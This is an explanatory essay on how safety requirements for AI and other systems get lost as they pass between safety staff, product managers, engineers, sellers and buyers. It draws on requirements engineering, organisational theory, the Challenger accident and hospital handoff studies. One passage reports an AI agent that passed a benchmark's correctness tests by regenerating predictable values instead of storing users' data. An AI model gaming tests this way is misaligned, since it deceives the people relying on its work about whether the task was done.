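# How safety requirements get lost between engineers, product managers and procurement staff

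## What a safety requirement is and whose hands it passes through

A safety requirement is a condition that a system must meet in the world to prevent a particular harm. The person who first wants the harm prevented seldom builds, tests, sells or buys the system. The people who do each restate the condition for the next reader, in a product brief, test plan, brochure or contract, and parts of it can be lost along the way. Most of the vocabulary for describing this process comes from safety engineering and from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system should achieve and what it must do to achieve it. Both fields are decades older than today's AI products.

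### An invented hospital

In an invented example, a hospital buys an AI assistant that sorts the messages patients send to their doctors. A clinical safety officer at the company that makes the assistant wants to prevent staff from missing a message from a patient in danger. The product manager writes this in the product brief as "escalates urgent messages". The engineer turns it into "95% recall on the test set", meaning that the assistant flags 95% of the truly urgent messages in that set. In the company's brochure, this becomes "95% accurate escalation". The hospital's buyer reads the brochure and writes into the contract that the "vendor shall provide an escalation feature".

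Now suppose that patients send 1,000 urgent messages. Of these, 800 are in English, and the assistant flags 95% of them, or 760. The other 200 are in other languages. The test set held no such messages, and here the assistant flags only 70%, or 140. That makes 900 flagged messages. But 40% of them arrive at night, when nobody reads the inbox, so staff see 540 in time:

(0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70) × 0.60 = 0.54

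Every percentage in the paperwork is still 95%, and the engineer measured it honestly. Of the 1,000 urgent messages, staff miss 460. The assistant failed to flag 100 of these and correctly flagged the other 360, but nobody read those until morning. With a perfect model that flagged all 1,000, staff would still see only 600 in time. If a night nurse read the imperfect model's flags, 900 would be seen in time. The larger improvement therefore requires a change outside the software, by people who never saw the engineer's test report.

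Real message-sorting shows gaps of this kind, some of them wider. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested a range of AI tools on 2,000 text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and on 41 practice cases made up by physicians. Three physicians had judged whether each patient's message described a hazard. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both since superseded, caught 81.5% and 85.2% of the hazards in the made-up cases, but only 29.7% and 32.1% of those in the patients' messages. When the team gave the models similar messages that physicians had already labelled, both reached 100% on the made-up cases but fell to 21.8% and 26.1% on the real ones. Accepting that change because of the made-up cases would have made the tool worse for patients. The practice set contained only 27 hazards,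 so its percentages are rough, but that is far from enough to explain the gap.

The seller's change of wording from recall to accuracy can hide missed hazards. Accuracy is the share of all messages, urgent or not, that a tool sorts correctly. Physicians found a hazard in 8.25% of the real messages, so a tool that flagged nothing would have missed every hazard and still been 91.75% accurate. Recall, however, does not account for false alarms. One screen that Basu and colleagues tuned to catch 85.5% of the hazards flagged 729 of every 1,000 messages, and such a screen helps only where staff have time to read every message it flags.

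It is also plausible that a message would arrive at night, when nobody is monitoring the inbox. In *An Internet-Based Patient-Provider Communication System*, a randomised trial from 2005, patients sent 73% of their portal messages and requests outside clinic hours, though that count includes requests for appointments and prescriptions. Patients do use such channels in emergencies. Lanham, Leykum and Pugh (2018), in *Examining the Complexity of Patient-Outpatient Care Team Secure Message Communication*, read 70 message threads from clinics for US veterans and found urgent matters, such as suicidal thoughts, in three. One of the three still appeared unresolved after they searched the patient's medical record.

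### Requirement, specification, assumption

People in the hospital story could use "requirement" to mean at least five different things. Giving each one its own name lets us say which one was lost.

| Term | Meaning | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Safety intent | The harm someone wants prevented, and why, before anyone turns it into a checkable statement | No patient in danger should go unnoticed, because a delay could kill |
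| Safety requirement | A condition the system must meet in the world for the intent to be satisfied, written down or not | Staff see at least 95% of urgent messages in time to act |
| Specification | What the system itself must do, stated so that engineers can build and test it | The assistant flags at least 95% of urgent messages like those in the test set |
| Domain assumption | A fact about users, staff or surroundings that must hold for the specification to deliver the requirement | Patients' messages resemble the test set; someone reads the inbox at all hours |
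| Acceptance criterion | The test or threshold by which someone judges a piece of work finished | 95% recall on the test set |

"No patient" in the top row becomes "at least 95%" in the second. An engineer made this change by choosing a threshold, and so decided that up to one urgent message in twenty may go unseen. That may be reasonable, since no sorting tool is perfect, but it is a safety decision.

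The product manager's line, "escalates urgent messages", is missing from the table because it names a feature and doesn't rule out any harm. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) distinguishes system requirements, which express what users want from a system, from safety requirements, which limit the harm it may do even while it works as intended. In the paper's example, a self-driving car has a system requirement to move into the right lane for a turn. Its safety requirement is not to cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, driving at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could meet the system requirement at every turn and still cause collisions. Similarly, the hospital's assistant could escalate urgent messages and still do harm if its flags led nurses to stop reading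 the unflagged ones.

The computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out how these pieces fit together in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). Their relation, in the notation common today, is

S, K ⊢ R

where S is the specification, K the domain assumptions and R the requirement. The turnstile symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from S and K together. University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary based on the paper, marks the difference by grammatical mood. R and S are wishes: they describe the world as someone would like the machine to make it. K is a plain statement about the world as it is, with or without the machine. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, adds a strict condition, which is that R must follow "with no further knowledge of the environment". If a reader needs one more fact to get from S to R, then K is incomplete.

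The assistant delivered to the hospital still met the engineer's specification, S, and flagged 95% of urgent messages like those in the test set. But the two assumptions in K did not hold there, and neither appeared in the brochure or the contract. One was false for 200 of the 1,000 messages, and the other was false every night. Without K, meeting S did not ensure that the requirement, R, was met, and the result fell 41 percentage points short of R.

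The engineer should not be blamed for working from S alone, because a specification is meant to make that possible. As Jackson explains, it allows programmers to judge whether their software is adequate without considering the surroundings or the customer's requirement. This saves a great deal of effort, but somebody else has to look after K. Zave, looking back on the 1997 paper, summarises its lesson about requirements as "the environment is not the most important thing—it is the only thing". Yet an organisation can easily adopt this division of labour without making anyone responsible for K.

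Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, divides domain assumptions into hypotheses about the world and expectations of people. The assumption that patients write in English is a hypothesis, and a sample of last year's messages would have refuted it. An example of an expectation is that someone reads the inbox at night, which the hospital has to make true by writing a rota and paying for it. Van Lamsweerde recommends writing down the whole inference from S and K to R as a "satisfaction argument", so that when an assumption stops holding, the team can find every specification that depended on it. This is one form of traceability, the ability to follow a requirement from its origin to the design, the test and the release decision, and back. Safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting, apply a similar idea to a whole system.

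Estimates of how often K is the weak point rest more on expert judgement than on counts. *Gathering Requirements*, a chapter of Kästner's textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (2025), observes that engineers focus mostly on code that departs from its specification, while wrong assumptions seem the more pressing problem in almost all discussions of safety, security and fairness. Its standard example is Lufthansa flight 2904, which overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993. The requirement was that the thrust reversers, which help a plane brake after landing, must never engage in the air. Software cannot directly detect whether a plane is in the air, so it blocked the reversers unless each landing gear carried at least 6.3 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. On the wet and windy runway, neither condition was met until several seconds after touchdown. The code matched the specification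 and the requirement was sound, but the specification relied on a false assumption about how the sensor readings showed whether the plane was in the air.

Machine-learning systems depend more heavily on K. A conventional specification describes behaviour, whereas "95% recall on the test set" describes a result on one collection of data, which is useful to a hospital only if its own messages resemble that data. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) apply Zave and Jackson's relation to such systems and argue that failures often arise because developers leave assumptions unstated or because the world changes and the assumptions no longer hold. They varied the conditions in a driving simulator and found that an automatic braking system failed to brake properly in some cases, such as when small children were crossing or the weather was bad. Some of these failures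 called for a better model, but the remedy for extreme fog was to state that the system was never meant to drive in it, which is a correction to K.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction for software that AI agents write. It calls the difference between what people want and what they have recorded the requirement gap, and the difference between the assumed and the real surroundings the model gap. Narrowing one does not necessarily narrow the other. In the hospital case, adding Spanish messages to the test set would not add the missing words "in time" to the engineer's task.

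All of this also applies to companies building frontier AI, except that they cannot write K in full. The maker of a message-sorting tool can at least visit a hospital, but the maker of a general-purpose model does not know most of the settings in which people will use it. Khlaaf argues that evaluating the safety of such models is intractable without a defined range of operating conditions, because they have too many possible applications. Downstream developers, the businesses that build products on a model made by others, then have to supply much of K, and a satisfaction argument for the finished product needs facts from both companies.

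### Who does what

A handoff is the point where one role, team or organisation passes work, and the conditions attached to it, to another. Safety or policy staff decide which harms matter and how much risk is tolerable. Product managers decide what to build and for whom. Krentsel and colleagues describe them as delegates who represent users and have to find out what those users want. Engineers turn the brief into a specification and a working system. For AI products, "engineer" covers several jobs, and Nahar, Zhou and colleagues (2021) interviewed 45 practitioners in 28 organisations about collaboration between just two of these, data scientists and software engineers. Testers compare the system with the acceptance criterion. The buyer's procurement staff compare offers and agree the contract.

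In the hospital example, the work changes hands when the safety officer briefs the product manager, when the brief becomes an engineering task, when the test result becomes sales material, when the sales material becomes a contract, and when the hospital gives the tool to nurses. After that, any model update or change to the night rota can make an assumption false, and there is no formal handoff to prompt anyone to check.

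Official guidance divides the duties in a similar way. *Appendix A* of the AI risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists who does what. Design staff, including product managers, domain experts and data scientists, document a system's objectives, requirements and underlying assumptions. Testers validate those assumptions against the intended setting. The appendix has only one sentence on procurement, which describes people with financial, legal or policy authority to acquire AI from someone else and does not mention assumptions. NIST warns that an outside supplier's tolerance for risk may differ from that of the organisation using the product. It also recommends, as a best practice, that the people who build a model be separate from those who verify it, which guards against people checking their own work but adds a handoff.

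In a comment to NIST on a draft of the framework, the Center for Inclusive Change listed who might meet at the point of sale. The buyer's side includes procurement staff, domain experts, engineers, lawyers and risk experts. The supplier's side has sales, marketing, implementation staff, product managers, legal and finance, but no engineers or testers. If a real sale followed that list, a product manager or an implementation specialist would have to know that the test set was all in English, and think to mention it, for the hospital to find out.

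There may also be little in writing to hand over. *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2022), a review of 43 studies published up to mid-2021, cites an earlier finding that most machine-learning models had no requirements specification. That finding predates the current generation of products.

### Six fates of a requirement

A requirement that fails to protect anyone may have met any of six fates, and one case can show several of them.

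- Nobody ever writes it down. The safety officer takes it for granted that "escalate" means a human being looks at the message promptly, and the brief omits it.
- Someone narrows it. "No patient in danger" becomes "95% of the urgent messages in an English test set".
- It gets cut off from its reason or its assumptions. The figure of 95% travels into the brochure and the language of the test set stays behind.
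- It has no owner. The vendor supposes that the hospital staffs the inbox, the hospital supposes that the product deals with urgent messages, and the night belongs to nobody.
- Nobody tests it. The team measures whether the assistant flags a message and never measures how long a flagged message waits for a reader.
- Someone understands it and overrules it. A hospital manager reads a clear memo about the night inbox and decides against paying for a nurse.

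The requirement was lost in transmission only in the first five cases. In the last, the manager received the full requirement and the reason for it, and decided not to follow it. A better template or a clearer memo would not have changed that decision. The remedy, if there is one, depends on who has the authority to refuse a launch. Both situations look alike from outside, since the patient writes at night and nobody answers, so a record of the decision is needed to tell them apart.

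Some conditions stay unwritten because everyone thinks them obvious. Krentsel and colleagues describe an AI agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple kind of database. It made the store six times faster and passed every correctness test by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values instead of storing them. Nobody had written that a store must keep what its users put in. This was a tacit requirement, one that guides decisions but that nobody records. Other conditions stay unwritten because nobody has thought of them yet. In another of their examples, someone realises that large refunds need human approval only after an agent has paid out the first one. No handoff could have lost that requirement, because it didn't exist until then.

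A case counts as a handoff loss if the requirement can be shown to exist upstream and to be missing or altered downstream. The best upstream evidence is a document, though an email or consistent testimony may be enough. For a tacit requirement, testimony is usually the only evidence. Identical wording downstream does not prove that the requirement survived, because two teams can read the same words differently. "Prioritize VIP traffic", an example from Krentsel and colleagues, can mean one thing to a networking team and another to a billing team.

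By this test, the Warsaw accident as described in the textbook chapter is not a handoff loss, because nothing in that account suggests that anyone upstream held a correct assumption that later disappeared. The hospital's language problem counts as one if the engineer noted in the test report that all the messages were in English and the brochure left this out. The night inbox is harder to classify. The nurses knew the hours and the vendor's engineer did not, so the fact had to travel from the hospital to the vendor, in the opposite direction to the sale. It was lost in a handoff if a nurse told the buyer and the buyer left it out of the tender, but if nobody asked the nurses, it never entered the chain.

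The test is strict and will undercount lost requirements, because conversations leave no record. Memory can't reliably fill the gap, since people who remember an accident may mistakenly remember having warned of it. The test also doesn't establish causation. Even if a condition was dropped from a contract, the hospital might not have acted on it had it stayed in.

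## Why requirements change when they cross between groups

Documents from both sides of a handoff can show that a condition disappeared, but they seldom show why. Some researchers blame differences in what groups mean and want. Others blame the rewards their employer offers, or an organisational structure that keeps facts from the people who decide. The first explanation suggests negotiation as a remedy, the second a change in pay, and the third a change in who reports to whom. These theories come from studies of manufacturers, a museum, schools and NASA, so applying them to AI companies relies on analogy.

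### Language and interests

In *Transferring, Translating, and Transforming* (2004), the management scholar Paul Carlile distinguishes three kinds of boundary between groups by what it takes to share knowledge across them. At a syntactic boundary, a common language is enough. If two engineers agree on how to calculate recall, one can send the other the figure. At a semantic boundary, people use the same word for different things. A safety officer may call a message urgent if the patient is in danger, while a clinic nurse uses the word for any message that needs an answer today. At a pragmatic boundary, people have different interests, so they need to bargain as well as agree on words and meanings, and one side may have to give something up.

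Carlile's earlier fieldwork helps explain why clear writing may not settle such conflicts. For *A Pragmatic View of Knowledge and Boundaries*, he observed four departments that depended on each other to make a mass-produced product, and described their knowledge as "localized, embedded, and invested". People have spent years developing a way of working, and a new requirement from another department can devalue it.

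Problems arise when people just send a document across a pragmatic boundary. Carlile (2004), in *The Dynamics of Firm Knowledge and Competitive Advantage*, illustrates this with jet engines. In the early 1990s General Electric began selling engines at cost and earning its money from servicing them, so it needed engines that were easy to service. It gave maintenance staff a way to work with the designers and, in some cases, to press for design changes. Its rival Pratt & Whitney also recognised that servicing mattered and bought service companies, but it largely kept its existing designs and internal balance of power. Although it knew what customers wanted, it usually lost money servicing its own engines, while it made money servicing General Electric's. This is a single case, described after the outcome was known, and General Electric's pricing may explain its success as much as the cooperation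 between its maintenance staff and designers.

Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, are more hopeful about shared documents. They studied a zoology museum in Berkeley whose director, Joseph Grinnell, relied on amateur naturalists, trappers and farmers to supply specimens for his research on evolution. Few of them needed to know his theories. They cooperated through what the paper calls boundary objects, which are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way and stable enough for all of them to recognise. For example, the amateurs' and biologists' maps shared the same outline of California, but the amateurs' showed campsites and trails and the biologists' showed ecological zones. The specimen collection, the concept of a species and the standard forms that collectors filled in were also boundary objects.

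A product brief can be a boundary object, something that several groups share but interpret differently. "Escalates urgent messages" can mean a classifier to an engineer, a selling point to a salesperson and a duty to a nurse. But Star (2010), in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, complained that later writers had reduced the concept to this flexibility. The original concept also included people going back and forth between the loose shared version and their precise local versions. This back-and-forth is missing if every team reads the brief once and never compares its version with the others'.

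Carlile's framework is too broad in predicting that shared documents will fail where interests differ, even if everyone understands the words. At the museum, trappers wanted money and Grinnell wanted data, but the forms worked because the museum paid the trappers and asked nothing of the amateurs that would spoil their camping trips. The prediction is more plausible for conflicts in which one side loses and nobody compensates it. It would be wrong there too if, in many such conflicts, a good glossary alone kept the requirement intact.

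### Rewards

A requirement can also disappear when everyone understands it and nobody objects to it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), starts with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and clear writing, which the tests did not measure, and the paper turns this concern into a model.

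In a simple version, an employee divides time between task 1, which the employer can measure, and task 2, which it cannot. The employer pays a fixed salary plus a bonus at rate α₁ for results on task 1 and α₂ for results on task 2. An hour is equally tiring whichever task it goes to. An employee who follows the money will therefore work on both tasks only if an extra hour earns the same on each:

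α₁ = α₂

Nobody can measure task 2, so the employer can't offer a bonus for it (α₂ = 0). If the employer needs both tasks done, the bonus for task 1 must also be zero (α₁ = 0), because any bonus for task 1, however accurate the measurement, draws all the effort away from task 2. The employer therefore pays a flat salary. People still do the work because the model assumes that they work willingly up to a point and, within that limit, split their time as the employer asks.

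Suppose the engineer in the hospital example would, without a bonus, spend 30 hours a week improving recall and 10 finding out who reads the flagged messages. If each extra point of recall earns a bonus, the engineer gives up money by spending those 10 hours away from recall. Recall is itself a safety measure, so putting a number on one part of a safety requirement can draw effort away from the parts without one.

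The result changes when the tasks help each other. In a more general version of the model, the best bonus for task 1 is the following quantity, divided by a term for risk and measurement error:

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are how much the employer gains from a little more effort on tasks 1 and 2. C₂₂ measures how quickly task 2 becomes more burdensome as the employee does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much work on one task adds to the burden of the other. If the tasks compete for time, C₁₂ is positive and the best bonus for task 1 shrinks, falling below zero if task 2 is valuable enough. If work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and a bonus for task 1 also brings more of task 2. For example, an engineer who had to read the hospital's real messages to improve recall would soon notice that some were not in English.

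This model predicts that requirements without a metric will be dropped first, especially where the rewards for other work are strong. It would count against the model if teams with large bonuses kept unmeasured requirements as well as teams on flat salaries. The evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite is about pay and employment. For example, electronics firms were more likely to employ their own sales staff where they found individual sales hard to measure. That fits the model but does not show what happens to a safety requirement.

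To remedy this, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job with strong rewards and the others in another job with weaker ones. An AI company could do this by making a safety team responsible for domain assumptions and not tying the team's pay to product metrics. This would add a handoff, though, as NIST's separation of builders from testers does.

### Structure

Staff in an organisation can know something that the people in charge don't. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan (1998) uses the term structural secrecy for the way an organisation's structure hides what its parts are doing, even when nobody conceals anything. Staff work in different places and use different technical languages. Summaries leave things out, and rules meant to spread information can produce so much paperwork that people never read it.

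Vaughan developed the idea by studying NASA's decisions before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The shuttle had 60 million parts, and senior reviewers had to rely on what each engineering group told them about its parts. The group in charge of the booster rockets did not fully understand why the rockets behaved as they did, and its members had growing doubts. But it officially found that the design was an "Acceptable Risk", and each level of management passed that finding up to the next.

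Structural secrecy can occur even when the information reaches the decision-maker. In *System Effects*, a later comparison of the Challenger and Columbia accidents, Vaughan points out that everyone at NASA knew about the technical problems behind both, but the organization's structure obscured how serious they were. A researcher therefore has to check both whether a report reached the top and whether it still contained the engineers' doubts when it got there. Structural secrecy would not explain a case in which managers saw those doubts and went ahead anyway.

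Vaughan presents this as an alternative to the view that managers weigh the gains from breaking a rule against the penalty. She cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, only two of which showed careful weighing of that kind. This is weaker evidence against the multitask model, which assumes only that effort follows rewards, not that anyone calculates the harm. Vaughan's explanation is compatible with that model, since she argues that schedule pressure influenced managers and engineers before they consciously reasoned about a launch.

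AI agents may create new places for information to get lost. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) describes companies that move decision rules from formal software into plain-language instructions for an agent, such as rules for when to escalate an insurance claim or how to summarise a medical message. Such a rule may have no owner, version history or test record, yet the company remains responsible for the decisions it produces. Hydari and Muzaffar call this burden "rule debt". The paper is theoretical, and its examples illustrate the idea but don't test it.

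Organizational structure can also separate a policy from the work it is supposed to govern, which sociologists have studied since the 1970s as decoupling. Schools, hospitals and many companies need outsiders to regard them as legitimate, so they adopt the policies and committees that outsiders expect. These are general, and daily work is full of cases they don't fit. Strict enforcement would disrupt the work and expose the mismatch, so managers inspect lightly, keep goals vague and trust staff to sort out the details. Policy and practice can therefore differ without anyone lying. The theory predicts the widest gaps where outsiders find the results hard to judge, as they often do with the safety of an AI model.

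We still need evidence of good faith in each case. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational companies and found that firms under identical pressure had gaps between policy and practice for different reasons. Where local units responded without central coordination, some gaps were deliberate and others emerged unplanned. Organisations can also follow their policies and still miss the purpose, as Bromley and Powell (2012) point out in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*. The hospital's assistant similarly met its specification while urgent messages went unread.

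### When a change is an improvement

In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) argue that people work out what a principle means as they deal with particular data, users and tools, and that a concern may become stronger or narrower on the way, or be put off, redirected or lost. They reject the idea, which all of the explanations above can suggest, that a requirement starts out whole and is then damaged. They interviewed 14 people involved in designing or governing AI systems to combat human trafficking, a field they chose partly because its members share a moral purpose, which makes commercial motives a less obvious explanation for their differences. The sample is small and does not show how common each outcome is.

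They are right that somebody has to reinterpret a requirement before anyone can use it, as the hospital assistant's engineer did by choosing a threshold. But some reinterpretations serve the original purpose better than others.

Grinnell's museum shows how narrowing can help. He asked collectors to record details such as habitat and time of capture on standard forms, which removed what Star and Griesemer call "local uncertainties". His instructions explained how to collect specimens but not the scientific reasons. People with no training in biology could therefore supply data that specialists could use, then and decades later. Longer instructions might have driven them away. Star and Griesemer acknowledge that they know the director's and sponsor's side best, so collectors may have noticed useful things that the form had no room for.

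The phrase "Acceptable Risk" also removed local uncertainty, and in this case the loss did harm, because senior managers learned what the booster group had concluded but not how much it still did not understand. Grinnell had designed his forms for his own research and could return to the specimens and field notes. NASA's reviewers could challenge an analysis, sometimes aggressively, but they depended for evidence on the group that had produced it. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that leaving information out is safer when the person who relies on the result helps choose what to keep and can recover the rest.

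The same problem arises in the anti-trafficking systems. Developers need signs that a computer can detect, so "find people who are being exploited" may become "flag advertisements with these features". Research that Do-Ngoc and Carmel cite found some of the same features in advertisements for consensual sex work and in ordinary job offers to migrants. An investigator who receives only a risk score cannot see this overlap.

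### Telling the explanations apart

One event, such as the decision to launch Challenger, can fit every explanation. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against flying in the cold. Their managers overruled them, under pressure from NASA according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. That suggests conflicting interests, or rewards for keeping to the schedule. But the managers reversed the advice while their phone line was on mute, and Vaughan found that people at the two other sites never learned that the engineers still objected. The engineers did not know that people there expected the launch to be called off.

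Comparisons are more useful where the explanations lead to different predictions:

| Situation | If interests are the cause | If rewards are the cause | If structure is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requirement has a metric that counts towards staff bonuses, but meeting it costs another team money | The other team resists it or waters it down | It survives | It survives, because a number fits into a summary |
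| The requirement has no metric and threatens nobody's interests, but takes time | It survives once both sides agree on its meaning | It disappears where staff earn bonuses for other work | Specialists remember it, but it drops out of reports to managers |
| The decision-maker hears the engineers' doubts directly | The decision stays the same | The decision stays the same | The decision changes |

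An organisation could try the last of these before a real release. If the decision stays the same, structural secrecy is an unlikely cause, and the decision-maker may instead have judged the risk worth taking. Testing for decoupling would mean comparing companies whose results outsiders can check with similar companies whose results they can't. If the theory is right, policy and practice should be closer together in the first group.

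It also helps to establish who was supposed to do what. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) offers a method for mapping responsibilities in safety-critical AI, and builds on earlier work that separates duties nobody assigned from duties nobody communicated. A better handoff can help when a duty was assigned but not communicated, but not when it was never assigned, because there is nobody to tell.

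## Experiments on passing on warnings and on better handoffs

A better handoff helps only if information is getting lost and the recipient would act on it. Controlled experiments are rare in this field, but a few test one of these conditions. Their participants were mostly members of the public, hospital doctors or individual developers, so the results apply only partly to AI companies.

### Passing a warning down a chain

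Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, studied how people pass on information about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical whose safety is in dispute. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about its benefits and harms, then discussed triclosan with a second person who had not read them. The second person talked to a third, and so on. The team recorded every conversation in 15 chains and analysed up to ten people in each.

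They identified 61 separate pieces of information. In a chain they present as typical, the first reader mentioned 30 of these and the second person passed on 13. Only three of the original pieces reached the end, all of them distorted. People along the way also introduced seven new pieces, two of which reached the end.

Across all the chains, losses were heaviest in the first two steps. After that, each remaining piece of information had about a 20% chance of being lost at each step. Even at that lower rate, only about a third of the information would remain after the five handoffs in the hospital example (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

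Participants left out side effects, personal anecdotes and facts about where triclosan is used at similar rates, with no significant difference between them. They received a flat fee of 15 euros and had nothing to gain from leaving anything out. A requirement can therefore lose much of its content even without conflicting interests or bonuses, so a missing condition is poor evidence of anyone's motives.

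The chains' conversations also became less alike. On average, 53% of the information in one chain's conversation was absent from another's at the first step, and 87% at the tenth. All the chains started from the same articles, but one came to focus on Greenpeace protests, another on breastfeeding and a third on environmental damage. Similarly, two product teams that hear about the same hazard through different colleagues could end up guarding against different things.

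People's attitudes travelled better than the facts. Moussaïd and colleagues counted alarming and reassuring sentences, and their fitted curves imply that by the tenth step about 24% of the alarming ones remained and 11% of the reassuring ones. Participants who considered triclosan more dangerous tended to drop reassurance and keep alarm, though the correlation was weak (0.25). Receivers, in turn, moved towards the message they heard. The team's estimate of this effect was roughly

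new view = old view + 0.45 × (message − old view)

Here 0 means "not dangerous at all" and 1 means "extremely dangerous", and a message's value is the proportion of its alarming and reassuring sentences that are alarming. A listener who starts at 0.1 and hears a message at 0.8 moves to 0.1 + 0.45 × 0.7, or about 0.42, which is much closer to the warning but still below the midpoint. In the team's simulations, such a person is more likely to remove alarming statements than to add them. After passing through enough like-minded people, the message matches what the group believed at the start and no longer changes anyone's mind.

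The participants were already fairly worried about chemicals in food and cosmetics, with an average of 0.65, which may be why alarm outlasted reassurance. In a company whose staff begin by trusting the product, the same mechanism would favour reassurance, so the result may not carry over.

Other experiments have found that reassurance can spread faster than warnings. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments*, players could send their neighbours signals of safety or danger before a simulated disaster that might or might not strike. Safe signals spread faster than danger signals, and true signals spread no faster than false ones, so false reassurances spread faster than true warnings. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* found that this can change with practice. When a disaster was coming, false safe signals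 spread further than true warnings in the first round, but in later rounds the warnings spread further. A company that has never had a serious accident may be more like the players in the first round.

People in the triclosan chains could not keep a document or go back to the person who wrote it, as staff at an AI company can, and they had no job that depended on the facts. The experiment therefore probably overstates how much of a written requirement would be lost. It better matches how the reasons behind a requirement get lost, since a safety officer may explain them aloud in a meeting while only the threshold goes into the brief.

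### Passing information between AI companies

Companies also form chains when one builds on another's model. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) draws these chains as directed graphs, where each point is a model or dataset and each arrow leads from a component to something built with it. In one example, software that reads scanned documents feeds a text-extraction tool, which feeds a model that predicts how good job candidates are, which feeds an employer's hiring tool.

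Suppose the employer has to explain each decision to the applicant. Here, an explanation is a set of numbers showing how much the result would change if each fact about the applicant changed slightly. The employer can estimate these numbers for its own model by running it many times with small changes. Doing the same for its suppliers' models could take thousands of paid queries, so it relies on the suppliers' explanations and multiplies its own numbers by theirs. If the final score rises by 2 points for each point of a supplier's "experience" rating, and the supplier reports that the rating rises by 0.5 for each year worked, then a year of work adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 point to the final score.

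Each of these numbers is an estimate, and multiplying estimates compounds their errors. For a single line of *d* models, Hopkins and colleagues prove that the expected squared error in the final explanation is at most

C₃^(d−1) × E + C₄ × (1 + C₃ + … + C₃^(d−2))

E is the squared error in the explanation of the model furthest upstream. C₃ and C₄ are constants that depend on how noisy the estimates are and how strongly the models react to their inputs. The limit grows exponentially with the length of the chain if C₃ is greater than 1, but levels off if C₃ is less than 1 because each model reacts only weakly to the one before.

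For example, suppose every model has one input and a true multiplier of 1, and each company's estimate is typically off by 0.3 in either direction. Then E and C₄ are both 0.3² = 0.09, and C₃ is 1.09. With one model, the typical error is 30%. With five, the expected squared error is 1.09⁵ − 1 = 0.54, so the typical error is about 73%, even though each company's own model is typically off by only 30%.

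The theorem covers only the length of a chain. To study width, the number of suppliers that feed each model, Hopkins and colleagues ran simulations with small neural networks and artificial data. They compared the explanation assembled from suppliers with one computed with access to every model. The two pointed in increasingly different directions as the chain became longer or wider. An applicant who followed the assembled explanation would also have had to change more to get a different decision.

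Hopkins and colleagues conclude that companies should be careful about passing on information of any kind, but requirements differ from explanations. An explanation is a measurement of what a model does, so it picks up new error whenever someone estimates and multiplies, whereas a requirement describes what a system should do and ten companies can copy it word for word without adding error. The theorem applies better to the measured claims that come with a requirement, such as each supplier's figure for recall. It also describes the position of a downstream developer who has to trust those figures because checking them would cost too much.

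Their second case study comes closer to a requirement. An upstream developer trains a model to meet a fairness standard, and a downstream developer then trains it further for a particular use. The finished model may not keep the upstream property. The downstream developer can undo it, but doing so sets back other goals. A frontier company therefore can't assume that a safety property it tested in its own model will still hold in a customer's modified version.

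The triclosan design would also suit chains of AI agents that delegate work to one another. An experimenter could give the first agent a task with twenty safety conditions, have it brief a second agent, and continue down the chain. The experimenter could then count the conditions that remain in each set of instructions, and check which ones the last agent obeys to separate conditions lost along the way from those that reached it but had no effect.

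### Structured handoffs in hospitals

Hospitals have tested a handoff method called I-PASS on real work, when doctors going off shift hand over patients to colleagues who may not know them. The method is named after its five parts: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the synthesis, the incoming doctor repeats the main points back. The contingency plans partly serve the same purpose as writing down domain assumptions, since they cover what to do if things do not go as expected.

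For *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014), Starmer and colleagues introduced the I-PASS handoff programme on children's wards in nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. Doctors in training attended a two-hour workshop and practised in simulations, and senior doctors watched their handoffs and gave feedback. Research nurses searched for errors in the six months before the programme and in the same six months of the following year, across 10,740 admissions.

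| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm from care that involved no error | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. Harm that involved no error did not change significantly, as one would expect if better handoffs caused the improvement. Handoffs still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

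All nine hospitals adopted the programme, with no random assignment and no comparison group, so another change over the same period could explain the result. The nurses who collected the data knew whether the programme had started, but the physicians who classified each incident did not.

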